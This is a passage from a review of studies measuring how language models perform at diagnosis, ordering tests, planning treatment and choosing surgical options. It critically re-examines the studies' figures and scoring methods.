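A looser scoring rule can explain the treatment figure, since 24 plans were fully appropriate and another 56 mixed appropriate and inadequate treatment, making 80 in total. Under that rule, the earlier study would have reported 67%. No combination of categories gives 82% for diagnosis or 88% for tests. The mean total score also conflicts with these percentages, as it was 5.9 out of 20, compared with 12.8 in the earlier study.

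The two papers seem to cover largely the same patients, so differences between patients don't explain the gap. The second paper describes a different mix of cases and dates them to 2024 instead of 2023. But both papers give the same mean age (50.5 years, with the same spread) and ethics approval number, and the detailed results add up to 100 patients rather than 98. GPT-4 also proposed the same number of neck CT scans, biopsies, PET-CT scans and blood tests in both. The second paper compares GPT-4 with Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and for eight tests its numbers for Llama 2 are identical to those Lechien and colleagues gave for the human doctors. The most likely explanation is that the two papers share much of their data and that one column has the wrong label.

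Maniaci and colleagues also say the earlier paper found 84% diagnostic accuracy, but it found 62%. The lower set of figures is the one to use until someone corrects or explains the discrepancy. In both papers, though, GPT-4 ordered more tests than the doctors did (in the second, 3.5 per patient against the doctors' 1.4).

### Studies in which every patient had the same disease

Two other studies report nearly perfect diagnoses, but on a much easier task. *The Diagnostic Ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 in Surgery* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested the models on 286 published reports of bowel cancer from a Chinese database. GPT-4 got the main diagnosis right 97.2% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 85.5% of the time. The models were given findings from the operation and from tissue under the microscope, so for most patients someone had already found the cancer and the model only had to name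 it.

The secondary diagnoses are more informative. GPT-4 found 90.8% of them and GPT-3.5 found 61.7%. These figures measure only recall, so they don't count diseases the models wrongly added.

In *Arthrosis diagnosis and treatment recommendations in clinical practice*, Pagano, Holzapfel and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the records of 100 patients with arthrosis (osteoarthritis) of the hip or knee. They removed the word "arthrosis" but kept the description of the X-ray. GPT-4 diagnosed arthrosis in all 100. Since every patient had it, a program that always answered "arthrosis" would have done equally well, and the study doesn't measure how often GPT-4 diagnoses arthrosis in patients without it.

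GPT-4 also had to choose between joint replacement and conservative treatment. The paper reports that it agreed with the specialists on 83% of patients, but the paper's other figures imply 79%. The specialists had recommended surgery for exactly half of the patients, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 78% of those patients and 80% of the others. The reported kappa of 0.58 also fits 79% agreement.

Recommending surgery whenever the records noted a reduced quality of life would have agreed with the specialists in 87 of the 100 cases, which is better than either figure. The note appeared for 43 of the 50 surgical patients and 6 of the 50 others. It was also strongly associated with GPT-4's own recommendations, so GPT-4 may have been responding to how the doctors described patients they meant to operate on.

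### Newer models and the tests they order

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, diagnosed difficult cases more accurately than GPT-4. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues tested it on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 70 cases that an earlier team had given to GPT-4, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Across 143 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% and ranked it first in 52%.

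Two physicians judged that o1-preview also chose the correct next test in 87.5% of cases and an unhelpful one in only 1.5%. These results contrast with the 18% in the ear, nose and throat study, but the task was different. These write-ups already contain most of the investigation, so the model has to find the remaining step rather than plan the whole investigation. The physicians also often disagreed about which answers were poor (kappa 0.28, despite 86% agreement).

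Planning all of a patient's tests is harder. In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave five models 957 published cases without the test results and let them request tests. DeepSeek-R1 had the best recall, requesting 44% of the tests the patients had actually had. The best precision, the share of requested tests that were in the case report, was 42%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had almost the same recall as DeepSeek-R1 but a precision of 23%.

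This reference standard is rough, because a published report may include needless tests and leave out routine ones. The effect on diagnosis is better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 90% of cases when it received all the results and in 72% when it had to rely on one round of its own requests, so its choice of tests lowered its accuracy by roughly 18 points. With unlimited requests, its accuracy rose only to 76%, partly because the models kept requesting results they already had or that were unavailable.

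*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) also measured the cost of reaching a diagnosis. It turned 304 of the journal's cases into exercises that open with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model holds the rest of the file and releases a finding only when the doctor or model under test requests it. If the real patient never had the requested test, the language model generates a plausible result, since answering "not available" would hint that the test was a poor choice. Software adds up the cost of the tests at one US health system's prices, plus $300 per visit.

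| | Correct diagnosis | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with orchestrator | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with orchestrator, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians were experienced generalists working on cases that a journal had published because they were difficult, so their 20% score is a poor guide to their ordinary work. It is more useful to compare o3's results with and without the orchestrator, which were both about 80%. The orchestrator is software from Microsoft that has one model play five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the orders for errors. With the orchestrator,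 o3 was as accurate as it was alone at less than a third of the cost, so most of the spending without it evidently wasn't needed to find the disease.

### The 29 vignettes and the evidence from 2026

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They used 29 vignettes from a medical manual's website and asked the questions in clinical order, from the differential diagnosis (the list of possible diseases) through tests and final diagnosis to management. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information. Many models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues concluded that models "collapse prematurely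 onto single answers" where doctors would keep several possibilities open.

The study used select-all-that-apply questions, and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. With ten options, a model that judged each one correctly 85% of the time would still fail about 80% of the questions. Cha's report in the *Washington Post* that the chatbots "got it wrong 80 per cent of the time" was based on this strict scoring. On the study's other measure, which evidently gives partial credit, overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The chatbots scored about 13 points lower on questions about tests than on those about the final diagnosis, and about 8 points lower still on the differential diagnosis.

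The evidence therefore supports the order of difficulty well, but premature closure less so. An answer failed if it listed one disease too many or one too few, and only a missing disease would suggest that the model had settled too early. Rao and colleagues didn't test any doctors. They also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores, and used public vignettes that the models may have seen in training, which could have raised them.

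Doctors did take part in the final version of the o1-preview study, which appeared in *Science* the same month and added 76 real emergency patients. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, at first triage the model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67.1% of them (51 patients), compared with 50.0% to 55.3% (38 to 42 patients) for the physicians. The model's advantage was largest at triage, when there was least information. This is consistent with Rao and colleagues, because models can do worst at the early stage and still do better there than doctors, who also find it hard. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions about a patient in real time.

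Results for other recent models depend on the specialty and the form of the question. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 diagnosed 35 of 40 eye emergencies correctly, GPT-5 diagnosed 34 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32. These differences are too small to rank the models. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) reports perfect scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on matching questions about prenatal diagnosis. On case vignettes from the same exam, the best model scored up to 25 points lower than the chief physician.

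None of these studies tested GPT-6. Given the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 on the journal's cases, it would probably make the correct diagnosis more often. It is harder to predict whether it would also order fewer needless tests, because o3 was far more accurate than GPT-4o but its workups cost nearly three times as much per patient. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) provides a public benchmark that could be used to check both. It is built from more than 7,000 of the journal's cases and scores the list of diagnoses and the testing plan as separate tasks.

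## Treatment plans compared with guidelines and specialists

A treatment plan is a series of linked decisions. For a woman with newly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, a doctor will normally begin with methotrexate, the standard first-line treatment. The doctor has to choose a weekly dose, add folic acid to limit side effects, and arrange regular blood tests, because methotrexate can damage the liver and bone marrow. If her joints are still inflamed after some months, she needs a second-line treatment, often a drug that blocks part of the immune system. Some of these drugs can reactivate dormant tuberculosis, so the doctor has to test for it first. If she has severe kidney disease or is trying to become pregnant, methotrexate is unsafe and the doctor has to start with a different treatment.

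Cancer treatment depends heavily on the tumour's stage, and the order of treatments also matters. Doctors may give the same chemotherapy before surgery to shrink a tumour or after it to kill any remaining cells. A model can therefore name a suitable drug and still produce a poor plan, so a study's results depend heavily on how much of the plan the researchers score.

### Rheum2Guide

In *Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients*, a study known as Rheum2Guide, Labinsky, Nagler and colleagues (2024) compared whole treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of rheumatologists at a German university hospital. They wrote 20 vignettes based on real patients with rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases, and included complications that change treatment decisions. The two models and the board each proposed a first-line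 plan, a second-line plan and a justification for both. Four senior rheumatologists from different centres rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| Median rating (range) | Specialist board | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline adherence | 4.0 (2.5–4.75) | 3.5 (1.25–4.5) | 3.25 (1.5–4.5) |
| Safety | 4.25 (3.75–5.0) | 3.75 (1.25–4.5) | 3.75 (1.75–4.5) |
| Completeness | 4.0 (3.25–4.75) | 2.6 (1.75–4.0) | 3.0 (1.75–4.0) |

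The raters also picked a favourite plan for each case and line of treatment. They chose the board's 110 times out of 160, GPT-4's 26 times and GPT-3.5's 24 times.

The board's lowest safety rating was 3.75, which was also the median for both models, so at least half of the models' plans scored no higher than the board's worst. The paper nonetheless describes the models' plans as mostly safe. It found no significant difference in safety between the board's first-line plans and GPT-4's, but with only 20 cases it could have missed one. GPT-4 suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for a patient with breast cancer and a clot in a deep vein, despite European regulators' warnings about drugs of this class. It twice offered hydroxychloroquine for rheumatoid arthritis, although the European guideline reserves it for patients who can't take the other standard drugs. Both models also often left out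 protective drugs, such as the antibiotic that prevents a dangerous lung infection in patients on strong immune-suppressing treatment.

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on adherence, which is surprising given its large lead on exam questions. The quarter-point difference in the medians means little by itself, because each score was an average over four raters, and a single rater marking a plan one point lower would lower its score by that much. The ratings of the two models also did not differ significantly.

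Length may be part of the explanation. GPT-4's plans had a median of about 2,270 characters, compared with 1,350 for GPT-3.5 and 217 for the board, and a longer plan gives raters more to object to. Both models also consistently recommended changing the main drug, whereas the board raised the dose of a drug the patient was already taking in one case and injected a steroid locally in another. Wider knowledge wouldn't correct this tendency. GPT-4's more recent training data didn't help either, since neither model proposed any treatment approved after 2022.

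Length is also a problem for the comparison with the board. Labinsky and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have recognised the models' plans by their length, and some may have preferred a plan because it read like a colleague's. The raters chose the board's first-line plan 63 times out of 80, but they agreed no more often than expected by chance about which cases were the exceptions (kappa of −0.03).

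### Early tests on cancer treatment

The best-known early study of cancer treatment tested GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, and its main result has often been misreported. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) wrote 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer and asked about each in four wordings. They compared the 104 answers with the 2021 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres.

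GPT-3.5 recommended a treatment in 102 of the answers. All 102 included at least one treatment that agreed with the guidelines, but 35 (34.3%) also included at least one that did not. Allegretto's trade press article, *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?*, put the share of faulty treatments at "over three-fifths", which is close to the share of answers that were entirely correct (63.5%). The original paper's discussion is also a little imprecise, because it refers to a third of the *treatments* when the count was of answers. Nearly all the answers listed several treatments, so fewer than a third of the individual treatments must have been wrong.

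In 13 of the 104 answers, GPT-3.5 suggested something that wasn't part of any recommended treatment, most often a local treatment for advanced disease, a targeted drug or an immunotherapy. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because any option in the guideline counted as correct and GPT-3.5 didn't have to say which one suited the patient or what should come first.

GPT-4 did poorly on a small test that required more detail. Researchers gave it ten cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* after 2022, and it failed to suggest adequate treatment in seven. Its advice was inappropriate in two of those seven and incomplete or too general in the other five, for example recommending "chemotherapy" without naming the drugs. Some of the vague answers might have passed under the scoring that Chen and colleagues used. GPT-4 also missed the diagnosis in two of the ten cases, which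 may explain some of the failures. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

### Liver cancer in Korea

*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared models' recommendations with the treatment that 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer had received. The models had the American and European guidelines from the year of each diagnosis. GPT-4o's recommendation matched the patient's treatment in 31.1% of cases, Gemini 2.0's in 32.7% and Claude 3.5's in 26.8%.

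ecancer, a cancer education charity, reported that models' recommendations for straightforward cases "align with clinical guidelines". That suggests close agreement in early disease, but agreement was low at every stage. What changed with the stage was the survival of the patients whose treatment matched.

| Stage | Patients | Treatment matched GPT-4o's choice | Death rate if matched, relative to unmatched (adjusted) |
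|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,064 | 28% | 0.74 |
| Intermediate | 5,265 | 39% | 1.01 |
| Advanced | 4,285 | 24% | 1.65 |

Patients whose treatment matched GPT-4o's recommendation lived longer in early disease but died sooner in advanced disease. This does not show that its advice would help or harm patients, because nobody was treated on it and the matched patients differed from the others in health. In early disease, GPT-4o usually recommended surgery, and the patients who received something else had poorer liver function. Many were probably too ill for an operation and would have died sooner anyway. In advanced disease, the matched patients were sicker. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of them but only 24% of the others, whose livers also worked better. The team adjusted for differences of this kind, but the registry did not record much that a doctor would consider, such as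 the tumour's exact position, frailty or the patient's wishes. When the team compared patients who had received the same treatment, those who matched GPT-4o's choice did not consistently live longer.

GPT-4o was also wrong less often than the low agreement suggests. In 876 early-stage patients, the disagreement was between surgery and ablation (destroying the tumour with heat), both of which guidelines recommend as potentially curative. Counting the two as equivalent would raise early-stage agreement from 28% to about 50%. They aren't equivalent for every patient, but the prompt required GPT-4o to name a single best treatment even where the guideline allowed a choice.

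Other disagreements are harder to justify. In advanced disease, GPT-4o recommended the cancer drugs sorafenib or lenvatinib for 857 patients who had received only supportive care. It recommended supportive care for 320 patients whose doctors had given them sorafenib. Physicians' decisions depended more on liver function, while the models' recommendations depended more on the size and spread of the tumour.

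The set-up may have contributed to this. The team uploaded the patients' data as a spreadsheet and asked each model to fill in a new column with one treatment per row. A chatbot given thousands of rows may well write a short program that applies the same few rules to all of them. GPT-4o may have done this, because it had 2,079 matches in intermediate disease and the same number for conventional chemoembolization, in which doctors inject chemotherapy into the tumour's artery and then block it. Apparently every intermediate-stage match came from recommending that one standard treatment. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, a smaller study of patients at a single centre, reports "substantial concordance" between models and specialists, so the Korean figures are probably a poor guide to what a doctor would get by describing one patient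 at a time.

### Rectal cancer and newer models

GPT-4o did far better when the questions came directly from a guideline. *Evaluating the Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o in Addressing Complex Clinical Questions* (Meyer, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 135 questions written from 45 pages of the NCCN guideline on rectal cancer. Two physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5. They gave 127 answers (94.1%) at least a 3, which counted as correct, and 121 (89.6%) at least a 4, which counted as accurate. The standard was generous, since the team allowed up to three clarifying questions per query. Without additional prompting, 102 answers (75.6%) were completely correct, which is the more useful figure for a doctor who asks once.

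The eight incorrect answers were concentrated in decisions with several conditional steps, where the result of one treatment determines the next. This fits earlier evidence that models are better at stating individual recommendations than at following a guideline's branches. The two physicians reportedly agreed perfectly (kappa of 1.0), which is surprising for 135 ratings on a five-point scale and raises the question of how independently they worked.

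Researchers have compared newer models mostly with tumour boards, meetings of specialists who agree on treatment for individual cancer patients. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, GPT-5 matched the board in 78% to 87% of 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases, depending on the prompt setup. In *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, GPT-5.5 matched a breast cancer board on 625 of 688 decisions (90.8%), and agreement was generally higher for drug treatment and radiotherapy than for surgery. The breast cancer figure counts separate decisions rather than whole plans. If a plan contained eight decisions and each had an independent 90.8% chance of matching, the whole plan would match for about 46% of patients.

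In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) show how much measured agreement depends on the definition of a match. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the relevant guidelines and the details of 30 patients who had undergone surgery, ran each case three times and took the majority answer. They divided each plan into major components, such as chemotherapy or radiotherapy, and minor ones, such as the sequence, class of drugs and duration. GPT-5.4 fully matched the German guideline in 21 cases (70%). In four more, it got the major components right but a minor one wrong, so counting only major components would have raised its score to 83%. It matched in all ten patients with stage I cancer but in only five of ten with stage II, where it is often uncertain whether to give chemotherapy after surgery.

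A newer model isn't always a visible improvement. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists rated how well models' recommendations for 151 melanoma patients agreed with the board's decisions. The ratings were favourable 94.4% of the time for GPT-4o, 93.5% for GPT-5 Thinking, 81.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 had little room to improve because the board had recommended surgery alone for two-thirds of the patients, but it was rated higher than GPT-4o for following the guidelines.

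The quality of this research is uneven. In *Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Care and Clinical Decision Support*, Tian, Lou and colleagues reviewed 37 studies published between 2023 and 2026 and judged only ten to be at low risk of bias. They did not pool the results because the tasks and measures differed too much.

### Writing a plan and checking one

A doctor could also write the plan and ask a model to check it. Two diabetes studies by overlapping teams suggest that GPT-4 was better at checking plans than at writing them, though the studies aren't directly comparable.

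In *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, Mondal, Naskar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and three physicians write treatment plans from the records of 50 real patients with type 2 diabetes. The researchers compared each plan with a reference plan based on American guidelines.

| Average per plan | Physicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing drugs | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Unnecessary drugs | 0.68 | 0.40 |
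| Wrong doses | 0.74 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 left out more drugs than the physicians did but added fewer unnecessary ones. The paper's overall error score, which also accounts for how many drugs the patient was already taking, showed no significant difference (0.46 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for the physicians). Like F1, however, this score gives every error the same weight. The instructions told GPT-4 to "be brief", which may have encouraged omissions. The doctor whose private practice supplied the records also helped write the reference plan, so the study measured both GPT-4 and the physicians against one practice's reading of the guideline.

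Eight of GPT-4's 50 plans (16%) had safety problems. Five raised the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Of the other three, one continued a diabetes drug despite repeated urinary infections, one continued a different diabetes drug despite heart failure, and one increased a statin dose despite abnormal liver tests. Mondal and colleagues didn't assess the physicians' plans for safety, so it is impossible to tell whether GPT-4's rate was better or worse than the physicians' rate.

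Two members of the team had earlier asked GPT-4 to judge whether 50 invented case summaries complied with the American guidelines. It agreed with an expert on 46 (92%, kappa 0.84). It caught 19 of the 22 plans the expert had judged non-compliant (86.4% sensitivity) and passed 27 of the 28 the expert had judged compliant (96.4% specificity). All four errors concerned changes to drugs or treatment, as did the errors in the plans GPT-4 wrote.

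Checking a treatment plan is easier in some ways than writing one, because the model doesn't have to name every drug the patient needs and only has to answer yes or no. An answer of "non-compliant" can also be correct for the wrong reason. The cases were probably easier too, since they were invented summaries instead of real records.

A larger share of GPT-4's alarms would be false in a clinic where most plans were sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans were non-compliant. With the same sensitivity and specificity, GPT-4 would catch about 86 of them, miss 14 and raise 32 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would be false. It could still be useful as a second check, provided the doctor didn't assume that every unflagged plan was compliant. The sensitivity is also uncertain, because it is based on only 22 non-compliant plans and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 95%.

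### Who is wrong when they disagree?

Most of these studies count a disagreement with the specialists or the guideline as the model's error. Sometimes it clearly is, since baricitinib is a poor choice for a patient with breast cancer and a recent history of clotting when safer drugs exist. In other cases the problem is the information the model was given. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* found that GPT-4 disagreed with the board on 12 patients, and attributed three of the disagreements to incomplete information in the referral and another three to GPT-4's failure to grasp the complexity of the case.

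Specialists also disagree with one another, especially where the guideline leaves the decision open. Soff, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, sent the same vignettes to certified bowel cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 123 replied. One vignette described a 68-year-old with stage II colon cancer that had grown through the bowel's outer lining but had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the centres, 28% preferred chemotherapy with one type of drug, 39% preferred a stronger combination and 33% preferred no chemotherapy. Two centres picked at random would agree about a third of the time. A model that gave the most popular answer would match 39% of the centres, and its apparent accuracy would depend on which hospital ran the study. The centres' preferences differed little where the guideline made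 a clear recommendation based on good evidence.

Of the 14 individual answers in which GPT-5.4 departed from the guideline on a major component, six recommended chemotherapy where the guideline treated it as optional. The tumour board fully matched the guideline in only 21 of the 30 cases, the same number as GPT-5.4. Each departed from it in nine patients, and five of these patients were the same. Krollmann and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that those cases were difficult. If the departures were unrelated, an overlap at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time, so the explanation is plausible but weakly supported.

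Chatbots can also follow a guideline more closely than doctors do. In one scenario in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, most of the chatbots' answers agreed with the guideline but not with the endocrinologists' most popular choice, so those answers were wrong when scored against the doctors.

Guidelines don't always settle which treatment is best. One of the Rheum2Guide patients had systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can scar the lungs. The European guideline then in force dated from 2017 and didn't include several treatments that later trials had shown to work. Both the board and the models chose newer treatments, which were good care but didn't follow the guideline. Another patient had a clotting disorder and had developed a clot while taking the anticoagulant apixaban. The models would have continued the same type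 of drug, which the European guideline permits in some such patients. The board switched to an older type, and all four raters preferred the switch.

A fairer test would present each case to several boards and score a model's plan by the share of boards that chose it. For the patient with stage II colon cancer, all three answers would then earn some credit, and a treatment that no board would consider would earn none.

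## Surgical planning, from the decision to operate to the choice of technique

A surgeon has to decide whether to operate, which operation to choose and how to perform it. For a patient with a narrowed heart valve, this means deciding whether to replace the valve, whether to open the chest or use a catheter, and details such as the size of the new valve. Guidelines usually cover the first decision most fully and the third least, so a model that learned medicine from text should do worse at each successive step.

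The published results mostly fit this, but they are hard to compare. Most teams tested a single decision, and a lower score on a different disease may only mean that the cases were harder. A yes/no decision is also easier to guess than a choice among several operations. The best evidence comes from two studies, on brain aneurysms and breast cancer, that scored more than one surgical decision for the same patients.

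### Whether to operate

Lumbar fusion joins two or more vertebrae in the lower back so that they no longer move against each other. Surgeons disagree about who needs it, and the North American Spine Society (NASS) has published criteria for deciding. In *Evaluation of GPT-4 concordance with north American spine society guidelines*, Khoylyan, Salvato and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 17 vignettes from an earlier survey of surgeons. Each contained the patient's history, examination findings and a written description of the scans. A panel of senior surgeons had already agreed on what the criteria required in each case. The team asked GPT-4 about each case three times and took the majority answer, which matched the NASS criteria in 15 cases (88.2%).

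The paper lists the answers case by case, and counting them gives this table:

| | NASS: fuse | NASS: don't fuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: fuse | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4: don't fuse | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The table matches the paper's other figures. Precision and recall are both 9/10, and GPT-4 correctly advised against fusion in 6 of 7 cases (86%). The paper doesn't report kappa for this comparison, but it comes to 0.76.

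The 70 surgeons in the earlier survey agreed with NASS 72.6% of the time on average. Khoylyan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 followed the criteria more closely than most of them, but the comparison favored GPT-4 because it was prompted to follow the latest evidence-based guidelines, whereas the surgeons were not asked to answer according to NASS. With only 17 cases, the 95% interval for GPT-4's score is also wide, from 66% to 97%, and includes the surgeons' average.

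GPT-4 also had three attempts at each case. It got 15, 12 and 14 cases right in the three runs, and its answers varied in four cases. Its score in the second run, 71%, was slightly below the average surgeon's. It was right all three times in only 11 cases (65%). Two of the four cases where its answers varied were patients with spondylolisthesis, where one vertebra has slipped over the next. The criteria called for fusion in only one of these patients, but for each of them GPT-4 recommended fusion in at least one run and advised against it in at least one other.

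In some other cases, GPT-4 correctly accounted for whether patients had already tried non-surgical treatment. Given two vignettes about back pain, it recommended fusion only for the patient who had tried such treatment. It made the same distinction between two patients with a spinal deformity, one of whom had not yet tried physical therapy.

The one unnecessary fusion was for a patient with stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. GPT-4 justified it on the grounds that the symptoms were prolonged and severe, the scans matched them and other treatment had failed. Those are good reasons to operate, but surgeons can often relieve stenosis by removing bone and ligament without fusion. GPT-4 may have been right that the patient needed surgery but wrong about which kind, so even this yes/no question partly tested the choice of technique.

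*Dr. AI Will See You Now* (Dagher, Dwyer and colleagues, 2024) covered more of orthopaedics. It tested GPT-4 on ten common conditions, using representative images and vignettes written from the records of ten patients with each condition. GPT-4's treatment plans agreed with the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' guidelines for 90 of the 100 patients and with the treating surgeon's plan for 78. For at least 12 patients, therefore, GPT-4 followed the guidelines but disagreed with the surgeon.

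Of GPT-4's ten departures from the guidelines, three were in carpal tunnel syndrome (a squeezed nerve at the wrist), two each in torn knee ligaments, rotator cuff injuries and shoulder arthritis, and one in a ruptured Achilles tendon. GPT-4 followed the guidelines in all 50 cases of hip arthritis, knee arthritis and the three types of fracture. (The abstract gives "30 of 30", which seems to count only the fractures.) Its most common errors were misjudging how severe or advanced the condition was, neglecting the patient's lifestyle or other illnesses, and missing a contraindication to surgery. Each vignette had a single, clear diagnosis, and patients with several problems at once would probably have led to more of these errors.

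Newer models also depend heavily on the patient's history. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 26 hospital patients with hip impingement, in which misshapen bones in the hip joint rub against each other. Half had surgery. With only the written MRI report, GPT-5 matched the actual treatment in 14 cases (54%), about what chance would give. When it also had the medical record, including earlier treatments and how the patient had responded, it matched 23 (88%).

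The other models did much worse with the same information. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 62%, DeepSeek-R1 58% and Grok-4 42%. Gemini recommended surgery for only five patients and missed nine of the 13 who had it. With so few patients, the exact figures mean little, but the gap between GPT-5 and the others is large, so we can't assume that every recent model can make this decision.

Unsurprisingly, GPT-4 did poorly when it had to rely on MRI reports of vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for balance and hearing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports and Recommending Treatment*, its treatment advice matched a specialist board's in 57.1% of cases. The study was designed to imitate a patient who uploads a report and asks what to do. Such a patient would benefit from adding their symptoms and medical history.

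### Which operation

An unruptured brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst. Doctors can monitor it with repeat scans or treat it. To treat it, a surgeon can open the skull and close the bulge with a clip, or a specialist can work through a catheter, usually filling the bulge with fine metal coils. *Comparative Analysis of AI Models in Predicting Treatment Strategies* (Overstijns, Nazeeruddin and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with a specialist board on whether to treat and which technique to use. The board had recommended treatment for 31 of 57 patients.

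| Model | Treat or leave alone | Type of procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 27% |
| Atlas GPT | 74% | 55% |
| Claude 2.1 | 70% | 50% |

Every model did worse at choosing a technique than at deciding whether to operate. Having more options makes chance agreement less likely, but that explains only part of the drop. GPT-4's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from about 0.8 to about 0.55, according to a rough calculation from the published proportions.

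The second column is also based on few patients. The paper doesn't give the number, but 22 is the only number up to 31 that fits all four percentages. The 22 were presumably the patients whom the board and all four models would have treated. With 22 patients, GPT-4 would have been right in 16, with a 95% interval from 52% to 87%.

GPT-3.5 was the clearest example of a model that could judge who needed treatment but not which technique to use. It was nearly as good as GPT-4 at the first decision, but it recommended clipping for 33 of the 35 aneurysm patients it would have treated. The board had chosen clipping for 14 patients and coiling for 13.

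In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) tested only the choice of operation. All 80 patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and were due to receive a new valve. A heart team of specialists at a Berlin hospital had chosen open surgery for 24 and a catheter valve for 56. The European guideline generally favours surgery for patients under 75 with a low surgical risk, and a catheter valve for older patients or those at high risk.

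The researchers gave the models either the original German reports (the two latest discharge letters and the results of the heart ultrasound, the coronary angiogram and the CT scan) or a short summary that physicians had prepared by hand, listing only the facts that matter for the decision. They tested both versions with and without a summary of the guideline, and asked each question ten times.

| What the models received | Kappa with the heart team, worst to best model | Catheter bias index, lowest to highest |
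|---|---|---|
| Original reports | −0.47 to 0.22 | 0.95 to 1.51 |
| Hand-made summary and guideline | −0.02 to 0.63 | 0.46 to 1.23 |

With the original reports, no model agreed with the heart team much more than expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest agreement, at 0.22. Adding the guideline to these reports made little difference to most models. With the summaries and the guideline, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-4 models reached substantial agreement, at just over 0.6. This suggests that the models had failed mainly because they missed relevant facts in the original reports, rather than because they lacked the guideline.

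Accuracy would have hidden this failure, because recommending a catheter valve for everybody would have been right 70% of the time.

Several models came close to always recommending a catheter valve. The bias index in the table is the number of catheter valves a model recommended, divided by the number the heart team chose. A model that recommended one for every patient would score 80/56, or 1.43. The maximum of 1.51 is higher, probably because of how the researchers handled answers that named neither procedure. With the original reports, every model except BioGPT, a small medical model, leaned towards catheter valves.

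Roeschl and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained more about catheter valves than about surgery. That is plausible, since the catheter procedure is newer and doctors have written a great deal about it, but it doesn't explain why the bias shrank when the models received summaries. Discharge letters list every past illness, which may make patients look frailer than they are. Google's PaLM 2 recommended a catheter valve for a 56-year-old man with almost no other illness, citing his age and comorbidities. When it also had the guideline, it justified the same choice with severe frailty and a previous heart operation, both fabricated. DeepSeek-R1 rated a 65-year-old man as high surgical risk because he was on dialysis, although two standard scores put his risk below 1%.

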